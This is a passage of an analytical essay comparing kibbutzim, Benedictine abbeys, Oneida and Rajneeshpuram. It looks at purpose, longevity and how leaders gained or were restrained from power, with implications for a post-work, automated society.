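In the late 1960s, a group of younger members around the journal *Shdemot*, disillusioned with socialism, looked for meaning in Jewish texts and traditional festivals. According to Jewish Review of Books, most members were not interested and preferred to stay at home and watch television.

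Leaders, writers and veterans made most of these complaints, and they had probably felt the mission more strongly than ordinary members. The founders were still highly committed in the late 1960s, and the kibbutzim did not empty as the mission faded. Leviatan reports that their population grew by more than 2.5 per cent a year from 1970 to 1985, faster than Israel's. The shortage of recruits just after independence is weak evidence of lost purpose, because the Holocaust had killed most of the young Europeans who might have joined. Losing the mission may have left the kibbutzim weaker when the debt crisis came, since people who no longer believe they are building a country have less reason to accept a smaller share, but nobody has found a way to measure that.

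The movement also found smaller missions. In 1975 one federation planned to start new kibbutzim, pay for youth movements and help immigrant towns. In a 2011 survey, three quarters of the members who responded still thought the movement should be involved in Israeli society, though agreeing with that in a survey doesn't commit anyone to act on it.

### The noonday demon

Monasteries relied much more on a fixed daily schedule. Benedict began chapter 48 of his Rule by calling idleness the enemy of the soul, and he set hours for work and reading. In summer his monks worked from early morning until about ten, read until noon, ate, rested and worked again until evening. In winter they read first and then worked until the middle of the afternoon. Eight services, one of them at night, broke up the day. In Lent each monk received a book to read from beginning to end, and one or two senior monks went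 round looking for anyone idling or chatting instead. Benedict called such a monk *acediosus*, meaning someone with acedia.

Evagrius of Pontus, who lived as a monk in the Egyptian desert in the late fourth century, called acedia the noonday demon because it attacked between about ten and two. In his account, the sun hardly seems to move, and the day feels fifty hours long. The monk keeps looking out of the window to see how long it is until dinner or whether a visitor is coming. He starts to hate his cell and his work. He decides that the other monks no longer love one another, remembers his family, and thinks of places where he could earn his living more easily.

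Evagrius advised the monk to stay in his cell, weep and pray, and to set himself an amount of work and finish it. John Cassian, who had lived among the Egyptian monks and later founded monasteries at Marseille, emphasised manual labour even more. His example was Abba Paul, a hermit who lived on food from a garden and some date palms. Paul was seven days' journey from the nearest town, so transporting his baskets would have cost more than anyone would have paid for them. He still gathered palm leaves and wove every day, and when a year's work had filled his cave, he burned the baskets and started again.

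Evagrius and Cassian gave advice on acedia but did not count cases, so we cannot tell how common it was. But monks would not have needed the advice if faith and a fixed routine had been enough to prevent boredom. Company may have helped. Evagrius wrote largely for men who spent most of the day alone, whereas Benedict's monks worked and ate together, and Benedict mentions acedia only in passing.

Present-day members of orders also describe the routine as demanding. In *Why monks outlive other men* (Petrík, 2026), Sister Cecília Kasanová, a Dominican in Rome, says that a nun's life is not necessarily easy or peaceful. Her day has set times for silence, talking, prayer, study, work, Mass and common meals. She thinks God, rather than the timetable, gives all of it meaning.

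### Company on the production line

Many jobs in kibbutz factories were tedious. *High Society in a Workers' Society* describes how workers coped. The factories had no formal managerial control, so the workers' relations with one another largely shaped how they worked. They formed close groups and talked a great deal, which made up for some of the unpleasantness. These groups also kept their members working by setting norms for how much each person should do.

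Sociable work does not seem to have reduced output. By Leviatan's figures, sales per worker from 1976 to 1990 averaged 17 per cent higher in kibbutz industry than in Israeli industry as a whole. Better machinery could explain the difference just as well as sociable work could, and the advantage disappeared in the 1990s. It is also unclear whether sociable work gave people a purpose. It may only have made the day pass more quickly, though that would still have relieved the boredom Evagrius described among monks.

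### Do monks live longer?

Leviatan regards life expectancy as the decisive test of whether a community gives its members a good life. It is easier to check than contentment, but people who live long lives can still be bored.

The best-known evidence comes from Luy (2002), *Warum Frauen länger leben* ("Why women live longer"), which used the registers of religious orders to follow 5,806 nuns and 2,594 monks who lived in Bavarian houses between 1910 and 1985. Luy wanted to know how much of the difference in lifespan between the sexes is biological, and he studied nuns and monks because they live in much the same way. He calculated their life expectancy at age 25 and compared it with national tables for 1924–26 and 1970–72.

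| Further years of life expected at age 25 | Orders 1910–40, Germany 1924–26 | Orders 1955–85, Germany 1970–72 |
|---|---|---|
| Monks | 42.0 | 50.2 |
| German men | 42.7 | 45.7 |
| Nuns | 42.1 | 51.0 |
| German women | 43.9 | 51.1 |

In the later period, monks could expect to live 4.5 years longer than other men. At the death rates of the time, 82 per cent of monks alive at 25 would reach 65, compared with 72 per cent of German men. Nuns had no such advantage over other women.

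The earlier period counts against sense of purpose as the reason monks later outlived other men. Monks in 1910 had the same faith and much the same timetable, but they lived no longer than other men. Tuberculosis may have hidden a benefit, since it spreads easily among people who live close together, and Luy blames it for the high death rate among young nuns. But his main explanation for the later gap is that the life expectancy of men outside the monasteries fell behind everyone else's because of how they lived. In a talk twenty years later, *Langlebigkeit*, Luy (2022) emphasised smoking, to which he attributed 1.9 years of the 5.2-year gap between Austrian women and men in 2005–09.

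*No Socioeconomic Inequalities in Mortality among Catholic Monks* (Schmitz, Lazarevič and Luy, 2024) compared two groups among 2,421 German monks born between 1840 and 1959. "Padres" had a theology degree and usually worked as priests or ran the house, while "brothers" cooked, gardened or kept the gate. Outside monasteries, men with less education die considerably earlier, but the two groups of monks survived equally well in every generation. Luy adds that both groups lived about as long as highly educated men outside, so nearly all the gain in lifespan went to the less educated monks.

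Educated monks did not outlive educated laymen, as they should have if purpose lengthened life. This is not conclusive, because the laymen may have found purpose in their own careers. But it fits a more ordinary explanation at least as well, that a gardener in a monastery had secure housing, decent food and medical care, no dangerous job, and companions who noticed if he drank. Less educated nuns did worse than comparable women outside. Luy suggests that exhausting jobs, such as nursing in shifts, may have been responsible, though these were as useful and as full of religious meaning as any in the Church.

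Selection could explain some of the monks' advantage. Monasteries examined applicants' health and turned away the seriously ill, and in some periods even the mildly ill. Yet the advantage was largest in later middle age, decades after the monks had entered, when the effect of a health check should have been wearing off. Selection by temperament is harder to dismiss, because a man willing to live under a rule may also smoke less. Schmitz and colleagues cite surveys that found no strong differences in background between members of orders and other people, but they do not rule out this kind of selection.

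In 2012, 1,158 members of religious orders, mostly in Germany and Austria, answered a health survey, about 69 per cent of those invited. More than 90 per cent said they were satisfied with their lives and work, according to the Klosterstudie project's newsletter, *Quaestio de Monasteriis* (2013). People who could not stand the life had mostly left or never taken vows, so the figure is a poor guide to how the average person would feel in a monastery.

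### Religious and secular kibbutzim

Comparing religious and secular kibbutzim comes closer to testing the effect of belief itself, since both shared goods and work in much the same way. In *Does religious observance promote health?* (1996), Kark, Shemi and colleagues matched 11 religious kibbutzim with 11 secular ones and counted 268 deaths among 3,900 people aged 35 or over from 1970 to 1985. After adjustment for age, the death rate was 1.93 times as high in the secular kibbutzim (confidence interval 1.44 to 2.59), and the religious kibbutzim had lower death rates from every major cause.

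In 1991 the team surveyed 437 people in ten of these kibbutzim to look for reasons. *Psychosocial factors among members of religious and secular kibbutzim* (Kark, Carmel and colleagues, 1996) reports no difference between religious and secular members in how much support or company they had. Religious members were less hostile and had a stronger "sense of coherence", a measure of how far people find life understandable, manageable and meaningful. Their odds of a high coherence score were about 1.6 times those of secular members. This is the most direct evidence here that a shared belief adds purpose to communal life, but the survey came after the deaths, so it cannot show that a lack of purpose contributed to them.

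JTA's *Study concludes kibbutzniks live longer in devout environs* lists other explanations the researchers suggested, including the calming effects of communal prayer and a carefully regulated life. Communal prayer is unlikely to be the main explanation, because only men are obliged to pray in a group and the difference in death rates was, if anything, larger among women (2.67 times, against 1.67 times for men).

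Smoking is again a plausible alternative explanation. *Health Behavior and Religiosity among Israeli Jews* (2007), based on 3,056 telephone interviews in towns, found less smoking and less stress among religious people. Members were not randomly assigned to religious or secular kibbutzim, and those who chose a religious one, or grew up there, may have had healthier habits to begin with. Still, a difference of nearly two to one is large, and matching the kibbutzim removed many of the usual explanations, such as income and housing.

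### Growing old on a kibbutz

Kibbutz members as a whole, most of them secular, also outlived other Israeli Jews. In 1984 a kibbutz woman of 50 could expect to live another 33.4 years, compared with 29.2 for Israeli Jewish women generally. For men the figures were 29.6 and 26.5. By 1995 the gap at that age had narrowed to about two and a half years for both sexes. Leviatan (1999), in *Contribution of social arrangements to the attainment of successful aging*, reviewed twenty years of research on older members and attributed how well they aged to their work, social ties and stable roles. He also found that well-being suffered in kibbutzim that became more like the rest of society. But kibbutzim often changed because they were in financial trouble, and that trouble could have worried older members whatever the rules on pay.

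Leviatan denies that kibbutz members live longer because kibbutzim attracted healthy people. He argues that such people would have had lower death rates when young, whereas the members' advantage appeared only from age 50, when good care for the old starts to matter. His own earlier figures fit this only for men. Leviatan, Cohen and Jaffe-Katz (1986) found in *Life expectancy of kibbutz members* that kibbutz women had lower death rates from age 30. Kibbutz men had higher death rates until 49, but so many of them volunteered for combat units that deaths in war could have hidden an advantage in health. Kibbutz members were also better educated than other Israeli Jews and more often of European origin, and a comparison with the whole Jewish population does not adjust for these differences.

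Leviatan's explanation is still believable, since old members could keep working among the same neighbours. These studies do not show whether the job helped because it was useful or because it provided regular hours and company.

### Two philosophers on life without work

John Danaher, a philosopher at the University of Galway, would welcome the end of paid work. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019) he argues that most jobs are bad for people and getting worse. But he worries that machines would also take over the tasks that matter most, such as curing diseases. An achievement requires someone to bring about a good result through their own skill and effort, so when a machine finds the cure, no human has achieved it. Danaher considers merging people with machines to help people keep up, but he prefers that they turn to games. He uses the philosopher Bernard Suits's definition of playing a game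 as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. Players can still develop skill, courage and friendships, even though the result hardly matters outside the game.

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom distinguishes "shallow redundancy", when nobody needs a job, from "deep redundancy", when leisure loses its point as well. There is less reason to go running if a pill keeps you fit, or to study if a device can put the knowledge into your head. He thinks such a society could abolish the feeling of boredom by altering people's brains, but he treats whether their lives would have a purpose as a separate question. His answers include activities people enjoy for their own sake, goals they set themselves or one another, and customs or relationships in which it matters who does a thing, as when your mother is in hospital and wants a visit from you rather than a robot.

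Abba Paul thought his work steadied his mind for prayer and that his soul depended on it. Weaving baskets and then burning them resembles one of Suits's games, in which players take on unnecessary obstacles, but Paul considered the work necessary. Monastic prayer fits Bostrom's last answer better. A machine could sing the psalms more accurately than monks, but the monks believe that God wants to hear from them.

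Neither book has been tested directly, because no population lives in the conditions it describes. The closest experiments are much narrower. In *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation* (2025), Wu, Liu and colleagues gave about 3,500 people short office tasks. Those who did one task with an AI system and the next alone became less interested and more bored. This counts slightly against Danaher, whose players would have to keep doing by hand what a machine could do for them. But the participants had not chosen the tasks, and few people write work emails for enjoyment.

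### What would get people up in the morning?

Members of secular communities mostly did work that somebody needed, and an automated society could offer much less of it. The friendships that made factory shifts bearable could form just as well in a choir or a football team. But factory groups could expect people to turn up because there were pipes to deliver by a deadline, and members of a choir with no concert booked have less reason to attend.

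Missions would be scarcer too. The national cause that moved kibbutz members most involved danger and an enemy, which is a good reason not to create another like it. Machines might do most of the work of ending poverty or disease. Kibbutzim had needy immigrant towns nearby to help, but a whole country has no such neighbours. Political and religious causes would remain, because people could not delegate their convictions to machines.

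A shared daily routine would still be possible under abundance because it does not require anyone's labour to be useful, and people seem to need one. In the early 1930s the psychologist Marie Jahoda and her colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose only factory had closed. The unemployed had far more time to read, yet loans from the workers' library fell by about half in two years, and many men could hardly say how they had spent the day. But the unemployed were also poor and ashamed of being out of work, which would not be true of everyone in a rich society where nobody had a job.

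It is uncertain whether people would keep to a timetable that served no purpose they believed in. Monks kept to theirs for God, and in nineteenth-century America stricter communes outlasted laxer ones only if they were religious. Secular groups keep festivals, training schedules and school terms, but usually around jobs that structure the rest of the week. Comfortable retired people come closest to living without that structure, and many seem to manage well. But forty years of work gave them habits and friends, and they can feel that they have earned the rest. A twenty-year-old who had never been needed would have neither advantage, and none of the communities described here has raised anyone in that position.

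## How leaders took control

The leader of a commune usually had more power over its members than an employer has over workers. An employer can stop paying someone's wages, but an abbot or a founder could decide where a member slept, whom they worked with and, at Oneida, whether they could have a child. Members who had pooled their property had little to fall back on if they objected. Many leaders seem to have used this power tolerably well, and communities that quietly replaced a bad leader left fewer records than those that ended up in court. Leaders who took control for themselves did so through decades in office, a claim to special authority, an appointment from outside, or a circle of friends who held no office.

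### Decades at the head of the federations

The German sociologist Robert Michels argued in 1911 that every large organisation comes to be ruled by a few. He focused on the German Social Democratic Party, to which he had belonged, because a party that fought for democracy should have been the least likely to lose its own. The party had too many members to decide everything together, so they chose delegates. The delegates controlled the party's newspapers and money, and soon knew so much more than anyone else that replacing them looked reckless. Most members were grateful to them and took little part in running the party. Leaders who depended on the party for their income then had a reason to protect their posts, even at the expense of the party's aims.

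Reuven Shapira, an anthropologist and kibbutz member for some fifty years, argues that a few leaders ruled the kibbutzim too, from the federations above them, even though each kibbutz held a weekly assembly and its officers stepped down after two or three years. Yitzhak Tabenkin led the Kibbutz Meuchad, a forerunner of the Takam, and Meir Yaari led the Kibbutz Artzi. Both men were prominent from the 1920s and kept much of their power until the early 1970s. Tabenkin formally retired in 1961, but in 1967 he defeated his successors on major policy questions.

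In Shapira's account, the short terms of local officers helped these leaders. A good farm manager who had to step down could go back to the cowshed or look for a post in the federation. The federation's heads kept their own posts and promoted people who agreed with them, so ambitious officers learned not to annoy them. Members lost influence over policy, and Shapira thinks many of the most inventive left. In 1944 loyal officials denounced a study of the kibbutzim because it included some well-meant criticism. Both leaders also came to revere the Soviet Union, and this reverence played a large part in the political quarrel that split Tabenkin's federation, and some of its kibbutzim, in 1951.

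Most members knew Tabenkin and Yaari as founders who had devoted their lives to the movement, and voting them out would have felt like ingratitude. Members also heard little criticism of the two leaders, because the critics had left or lost their posts.

Shapira thinks that leaders usually turn conservative and self-serving after ten to fifteen years in office. But by Shapira's own count, Tabenkin had led for fifteen years when he made his most admired decision, to set up the Palmach, the underground army's standing force. Shapira also blames the federations' leaders for the decline of equal sharing, arguing that capitalist habits spread from their offices to the kibbutz factories. But kibbutzim in the same federation had the same leaders, and the richer ones were more likely to keep equal sharing. Debt explains that difference better than oligarchy does. Many kibbutzim also hired workers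 against their federation's wishes, so the leaders' control had limits.

Shapira accuses other researchers of helping to hide this by accepting the leaders' image of themselves. The charge has some basis, since the federations ran their own research institutes. But Rosenfeld wrote about a privileged upper stratum as early as 1951, and researchers who study work or family life have an innocent reason to stay inside a single kibbutz. Shapira's argument is also hard to test because he holds that successful oligarchs hide their self-interest even from themselves, so a lack of evidence can count in his favour.

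### Noyes, Rajneesh and Sheela

John Humphrey Noyes led the Oneida community without being elected. His followers had joined because they believed God had chosen him, and anyone who stopped believing it had little reason to stay. He taught that people should keep company with those more spiritual than themselves, and he and the older members closest to him judged who was more spiritual. This ranking governed sex as well. If two people grew too fond of each other, the leaders might send one of them to a branch community in Connecticut. Noyes also claimed the right to be the first sexual partner of the community's girls, some of them barely past puberty.

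In 1869 Noyes began a breeding experiment in which he and his advisers decided who could have children. Fifty-three young women signed a statement that they belonged first to God and then to Noyes as God's representative. The community had about 58 children under this scheme over the next ten years, and Noyes fathered at least nine.

Mutual criticism might have restrained Noyes, but members did not criticise him unless he invited it, and anyone who complained about him risked hearing the complaint listed among their own faults. Opposition grew in the 1870s, as he was losing his voice and hearing. James Towner, a lawyer who had joined with a small group from Ohio, wanted members to have a say in decisions and questioned Noyes's rights over the young women. Noyes left at night after hearing that the authorities might arrest him for sex with under-age girls. He had used his position to gain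 obedience and sexual access to women, but he does not seem to have taken much money from the community.

At Rajneeshpuram, in Oregon, the leader's secretary took over his authority. Followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh bought a ranch of about 64,000 acres there in 1981 and built a town for a few thousand people, who worked long days without pay. Many had given the movement their savings. Rajneesh stopped speaking in public that year and passed on his wishes through his secretary, Ma Anand Sheela, who saw him daily and also headed the movement's main foundation. Members had no way to check whether the instructions she gave in his name were really his.

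In September 1984 people in Sheela's circle put salmonella bacteria in restaurant salad bars in The Dalles, the county seat, and 751 people fell ill. They were testing a way to keep local residents from voting in November, when they hoped to win control of the county government. The commune also bussed in several thousand homeless people as possible voters. On the ranch, Sheela's circle tapped telephones and bugged Rajneesh's rooms, and one member of the circle tried to kill Rajneesh's doctor.

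Sheela left for Europe in September 1985. Rajneesh then denounced her and called for an investigation. She later pleaded guilty to charges that included attempted murder and the poisoning. Rajneesh accepted a conviction for immigration fraud and left the country, and the commune soon broke up. People still dispute how much he knew about her crimes.

Most residents probably knew nothing of the poisoning, but they could see the armed guards and Rajneesh's ninety or so Rolls-Royces. Members who objected to orders risked expulsion. Many did not object, because they had joined to surrender to a master and saw even baffling orders as part of their training. Rajneeshpuram is famous for its crimes, but very few gurus' communes poison people, so it is more useful as an example of how much power a go-between can gain when members obey someone they cannot question.

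### Abbots who lived elsewhere

Benedict's monks chose their own abbot, but in later centuries popes and kings imposed abbots on many abbeys. Such an abbot held the house *in commendam*, or in trust. The practice began as a way to look after an abbey until it found a new head. By the late Middle Ages popes were granting abbeys for life to cardinals and other favourites, and an agreement of 1516 gave the king of France the right to nominate the heads of most French abbeys. A commendatory abbot drew an income from the abbey without living as a monk, and he did not have to be an adult. James V of Scotland obtained some of his country's richest monasteries for illegitimate sons who were still small boys.

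Armand-Jean de Rancé, a godson of Cardinal Richelieu, was about ten when he became commendatory abbot of La Trappe, a Cistercian house in Normandy. For about twenty-five years he lived elsewhere on the income from this and several other Church posts. When he took an interest in La Trappe in the early 1660s, he found only a handful of monks in dilapidated buildings. He then became a monk himself, which was very unusual for a commendatory abbot, and returned as the abbey's regular abbot, making it famous for its severity.

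French abbeys often came to divide their income into three parts, for the abbot, for the monks, and for repairs and other charges. Where the abbot owed the monks a fixed allowance per head, he kept more of the income when there were fewer monks, so he had little reason to admit novices. The monks could go to court over their share, but they could not dismiss an abbot whom the king had nominated and the pope had confirmed. They could not put pressure on him by stopping work either, because his income came from the abbey's tenants.

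A monastery could do well under an absent abbot. In the seventeenth century, commendatory abbots took part of the income of Saint-Germain-des-Prés, in Paris, but the monks managed most of their daily life under their own prior and produced some of the best historical scholarship in Europe.

### Friends who talked before the meeting

Many women's liberation groups in the United States around 1970 tried to do without officers or formal rules because they distrusted leaders. The political scientist Jo Freeman, who was active in the movement, argued in *The Tyranny of Structurelessness* that this hid power without abolishing it. Any group that meets for long develops a structure, because its members differ in talent, background and free time. If nobody states the rules, only the people who already have influence know them.

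In the groups Freeman knew, influence usually went to circles of friends. They had no need to conspire, because they talked between meetings, listened to one another more readily than to other people, and arrived with the question partly settled. Other members might sense that something had happened without being able to say what. Journalists who wanted a spokeswoman also picked "stars", whom the movement could not replace because it had not chosen them. A woman outside the inner circle lost her say in decisions, and because everyone agreed that the group had no leaders, she could hardly propose removing one.

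Freeman wrote from experience and did not count how often this happened. The anarchist Cathy Levine replied that small groups of friends were the movement's strength, and that formal organisation would bring back the hierarchies women were trying to escape. Freeman herself thought loose groups worked well for talking about members' lives, and for a narrow task among people who knew one another well. The survey of existing communities by Rubin and colleagues also counts against her, since it found more satisfaction with decision-making in communities without leaders. But the person who answered for a leaderless group may well have been one of its unofficial leaders.

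### A factory that stopped informing its owners

A community can lose control even if it keeps its democratic bodies. *Loss of democracy in a cooperative kibbutz industry* (Moskovich, 2020) describes the factory of a kibbutz that had not adopted the pay reform. The factory's great success allowed its managers to strengthen their authority without sharing information. Their decisions became increasingly authoritarian, and the community's democratic control became nominal. They also hired outside professionals and gave kibbutz members no preference. Some elderly members felt that the factory had abandoned its socialist ideas.

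The kibbutz probably put up with this because its assembly could not question decisions it had not heard about, and because few members wanted to sack managers who were making them rich.

Other kibbutz factories changed in the same way. For *From Self-Management to Representative Democracy*, Palgi, Moskovich and Achouch (2014) interviewed members who worked at two plants, other kibbutz members and former chief executives. Both kibbutzim limited their own privatisation, but the plants went much further. One sold most of its manufacturing and shrank, while the other grew and gave up most of its democratic features. Moskovich and Achouch's *From Collectivism to Capitalism* describes a similar change at a factory they call Newplast, where a general manager from outside the kibbutz accelerated it. The factory's old culture had favoured members, but the new one left no room for obligations to individuals.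 Such a manager, like a commendatory abbot, does not have to share the members' life, but unlike the abbot he is there to run the place, and its owners can in principle dismiss him.

Commercial success does not always make a kibbutz factory less democratic. *Communal Organizational Culture as a Source of Business-Success Sustainability in Kibbutz Industry* (2023) compares two factories that sell their products worldwide and have kept much of their original democracy. One belongs to a communal kibbutz with about 1,270 members and employs 1,400 people in Israel, 40 per cent of them members. The other belongs to a renewing kibbutz, which has given up equal sharing. Both factories prefer members to outsiders, and managers and workers remain fairly equal. Democracy survived in the second factory even though its owners no longer shared equally, while it became nominal in another factory whose owners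 still did.

*Loss of organizational solidarity in three kibbutz factories* (Moskovich, 2016) draws on 56 interviews. Each person interviewed suggested others, so the sample may favour people with similar views. According to the paper, there are more than 130 kibbutz factories, and a handful of case studies cannot show which outcome is more common.

### What kibbutz members reported in 2026

Palgi and Orchan's survey covers far more people, with 1,963 respondents, about half of them over 65. It is the twenty-fourth in a series that began in 1989. When asked whether senior people in their kibbutz misused their office for personal benefit, 37 per cent of those who answered said that this did not happen, 36 per cent said there were isolated cases and 27 per cent said there were more than that. The last figure has stayed between 24 and 29 per cent since 2009.

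The survey also asked people to rate their own influence. On economic decisions, 61 per cent rated it low and 13 per cent high. On social decisions, 45 per cent rated it low and 22 per cent high.

The table compares answers by how respondents described the kibbutz's economic state and by its pay system. "Similar" means the difference was not statistically significant.

| | All | Weak kibbutzim | Strong kibbutzim | Communal | Renewing |
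|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| See more than isolated misuse of office | 27% | 52% | 19% | Similar | Similar |
| Have a lot of trust in the economic management | 42% | 9% | 59% | 51% | 42% |
| Think the kibbutz involves members well in decisions | 41% | 15% | 52% | Similar | Similar |
| Are satisfied with their ability to influence what happens | 36% | 17% | 47% | Similar | Similar |
| Oppose giving all the assembly's powers to the management | 70% | Similar | Similar | 84% | 68% |

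Judging by members' perceptions, equal sharing does not seem to protect a kibbutz from misuse of office. But only about 300 of the survey's respondents lived in communal kibbutzim, so it could easily have missed a difference of five percentage points. People in communal kibbutzim trust their economic managers more, but this may be entirely because their kibbutzim are richer.

The gap between weak and strong kibbutzim is much larger. Dishonest managers may have made some kibbutzim poor. People in a poor kibbutz may also look for someone to blame, while those in a rich one may not look closely at what their managers do. The survey measures opinions rather than cases, so one notorious treasurer could account for dozens of answers. Answers also differed by age, with 33 per cent of people up to 65 seeing more than isolated misuse, compared with 19 per cent of older people.

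Low personal influence is weaker evidence than it sounds that leaders have taken control. In a kibbutz of 300 members with equal say, each would have a three-hundredth of the total, and many would reasonably call that low. It is more worrying that so few people in weak kibbutzim think members are properly involved in decisions. The written comments Palgi and Orchan reproduce include a call for openness about office-holders' pay and a complaint about expensive outside managers. Yet seven in ten respondents would not hand the assembly's powers to the management, so most want to keep the assembly even if they feel they have little influence.

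### Would plenty make leaders easier to remove?

None of these leaders needed a wage system to gain power, and hardly any relied on a shortage of ordinary goods. They needed control of something held in common, such as an abbey's estates or a guru's foundation, and members who had no practical way to remove them. The women's groups had little property, but their inner circles controlled the groups' decisions. Machines that produced plenty of food and clothing would not change this, and they would themselves be very valuable common property.

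Abundance would also take away the strike as a means of resistance. The members of Oneida and Rajneeshpuram did not strike, but their leaders would soon have noticed if they had. The monks of La Trappe could not have used that threat, because tenants paid for everything. People who lived on the output of machines would be in the monks' position, since whoever controlled the machines could do without their work.

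Prosperity might also make people less watchful. The members of Moskovich's kibbutz had a profitable factory and knew little about how its managers made decisions. If people in strong kibbutzim report less misuse because they are comfortable, complaints would fall in a rich society even if its leaders behaved no better.

Leaders would have less reason to steal food or furniture, although Noyes wanted neither, and a fleet of Rolls-Royces would not impress people who had their own. Disillusioned followers would find it easier to leave a guru if they could count on a comfortable life elsewhere, but not if the leader controlled everyone's income wherever they went. If a leader took control of a whole country, outsiders would be unlikely to step in as the law did against Noyes and Sheela.

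Abundance might weaken informal cliques more than the other kinds of control. Freeman noticed that women with full-time jobs could rarely attend every meeting or keep up the friendships that gave others influence. If nobody had to work, many more people would have time for both, though clique members would also have more time.

Long-serving leaders might gain from abundance, because the useful posts they hand out would be scarcer. Kibbutz officers who displeased the head of their federation could at least go back to the cowshed, where the kibbutz needed them. If robots did the milking, a responsible post might be the only way to be needed, so officers would have even more reason to stay on good terms with whoever appointed them.

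## Rules that restrained leaders

Benedict's Rule gives an abbot nearly as much power as Noyes had at Oneida. Benedict told his monks to obey the abbot as Christ's representative in the monastery. The abbot had to call everyone together before an important decision and listen even to the youngest, but then he decided alone (chapter 3). If the monks elected a man who would tolerate their vices, Benedict expected the bishop, neighbouring abbots or other Christians nearby to stop them (chapter 64). He did not explain how to remove an abbot who turned bad after taking office, so later Benedictines had to work that out.

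### Who can stop an abbot?

In a Benedictine abbey today, the monks who have taken solemn vows make up the convent, and each has one vote. They elect the abbot, traditionally for life, although some abbeys have recently limited his term to twelve years. They also vote on new members and on major business, such as buying property to expand the monastery. The abbot chooses his deputy, the prior, but the convent decides whether the candidate is eligible. A smaller council advises the abbot on contentious matters. The convent elects some of its members, and the rest are the abbot's officials. According to Rost and colleagues, the council can make decisions itself only in rare cases.

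Each abbey belongs to a congregation, a union of abbeys that usually covers one region. Abbots and delegates from the member abbeys elect the congregation's president. The congregation supervises the election of abbots, hears disputes that an abbey cannot settle and sends visitors to inspect each abbey every four or five years. Above the congregation, a monk can appeal only to Church authorities in Rome.

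The convent can therefore block a purchase, a new monk or a prior, but it cannot vote the abbot out. Monks who want him gone must persuade the visitors or make his position so uncomfortable that he resigns, which is possible because he can do little without their goodwill. They can oppose him fairly safely because a monk's solemn vows also bind the monastery, so one who argues with the abbot keeps his home, unlike the objectors at Rajneeshpuram.

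Some communities also plan their elections carefully. In *How to elect a prioress*, a community of Benedictine sisters explains that two sisters from other communities guide its elections. Months before the vote, members sit at tables of about seven and discuss what the community should work on during the next prioress's six-year term. They may talk about one another's gifts and limitations, but they may not campaign. They approve three or four statements of direction before they choose a leader, so the new prioress starts with a programme she did not write.

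### Why the abbeys lasted

Rost and colleagues took the long lives of the German and Swiss abbeys they studied as a sign that the rules worked. Their average of 463 years is cautious. They began with 133 abbeys for men, which had lasted 604 years on average. They then left out the years before 1000, when the Benedictines were not yet a distinct group, and ignored temporary closures. If an abbey had closed completely and reopened, they counted it as two, which raised the number of abbeys to 150.

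| What happened | Foundations | Average life (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Closed by outside forces | 79 | 568 |
| Closed through mismanagement | 20 | 387 |
| Became another kind of institution | 11 | 313 |
| Closed through failures of control, including hostile takeovers | 9 | 325 |
| Closed voluntarily | 6 | 540 |
| Still open | 25 | 287 |

Rost and colleagues attribute 26 per cent of the closures to bad governance, a category made up of mismanagement, failures of control and changes into another kind of institution. These 40 houses had shorter lives than those that outsiders closed, but the difference is weak evidence of how well they were run, because the German states dissolved most of the remaining abbeys in 1802 and 1803, and abbeys that had survived until then were usually several centuries old.

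Counting failures per year of abbey life is more useful. The 150 foundations lasted about 69,000 years in total, and failures of governance closed about one abbey for every 1,700 years of abbey life. If that rate were constant and outsiders never closed an abbey, about a quarter would fail within 500 years. By comparison, the religious communes of nineteenth-century America closed at a rate of about one for every 22 years of commune life.

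Benedictine abbeys were very stable, but their rules may not be the main reason. They owned land that brought in rent under almost any management, and a bad abbot could sell a field to pay his debts. The Church could send monks from elsewhere to revive a failing house. Abbeys also had few competitors that could force them to close. *A Monastic Perspective on Corporate Governance* (Inauen, Rost and colleagues, 2010) contrasts the abbeys' long lives with the ages of companies listed in the United States between 1978 and 2004, half of which were less than 23 years old. But companies have to compete, and many disappear because somebody buys them at a good price. A fairer test would compare the abbeys with equally rich religious houses that had weaker rules.

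Bad governance is also hard to separate from outside force. Weissenohe, in Bavaria, closed during the Reformation, but it also had debts, poor discipline and too few recruits. The monks of Kastl gave up their abbey in 1563 after a period of mismanagement. Rost and colleagues list ten such closures, in which the Reformation weakened a house without anyone closing it by force. Moving all ten from one cause to the other would change the share of closures attributed to bad governance by about 7 percentage points.

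No abbey in the sample has closed through bad governance since 1862, which Rost and colleagues consider consistent with the rules having improved. However, few abbeys were open in that period. Judging by their founding dates, those still open had existed for a combined total of about 2,800 years since 1862. At the earlier failure rate, only one or two closures would be expected in that time, and the chance of seeing none would be about one in five.

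### Good and bad abbots at Engelberg

Studying a single abbey avoids some of these problems, because its land and its Church stay much the same from one abbot to the next. Inauen, Rost and their colleagues studied Engelberg, a Swiss abbey founded in 1120. They used historical chronicles to classify its abbots as good or poor, then compared how the two groups came to office and how long they stayed.

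| | Good abbots | Poor abbots |
|---|---|---|
| Average time in office | 19.4 years | 7.5 years |
| Not freely elected by the monks | 11% | 67% |
| Came from outside Engelberg | 18% | 40% |
| Had a poor or unremarkable record before taking office | 6% | 79% |

The figures suggest that monks chose better abbots than outsiders did, probably because they had lived with the candidates for years. The record of commendatory abbots elsewhere supports this. But outsiders may have intervened at Engelberg when the abbey was already in trouble, and Inauen and colleagues note that poor abbots tended to follow one another. The monks who kept the records may also have judged an abbot more harshly if outsiders had imposed him on them. An abbot who died after three years also had little time to do anything a chronicler would praise.

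Even if the difference in time in office is real, seven and a half years is a long time to live under a bad abbot. Johannes Kummer, who lived lavishly at the abbey's expense, left office in 1429 but returned to it two years later. Ulrich Stalder, who had a reputation for being lazy and careless, became abbot in 1478. The people of the valley, whom the abbey also ruled, revolted after ten years, but he stayed in office for another year.

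### What visitors ask

A visitation matters most when the monks cannot restrain their abbot or are misbehaving along with him. The visitors, usually two or three in a Benedictine house, announce that they are coming and may send a questionnaire. They begin with a church service and a long talk with the abbot, then speak to each monk alone. They also go through the accounts, increasingly with help from professional auditors. They discuss their report with the abbot first and then with the whole community. In a house of a dozen members, a visitation takes three to seven days, and some orders send people back a few months later to see what has changed.

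The private interviews let a monk complain about the abbot without having to do it in front of him. Franciscan rules forbid a visitor to reveal the name of any friar about whom he has learned something harmful. But everyone knows when the visitors will arrive, so people have time to hide things.

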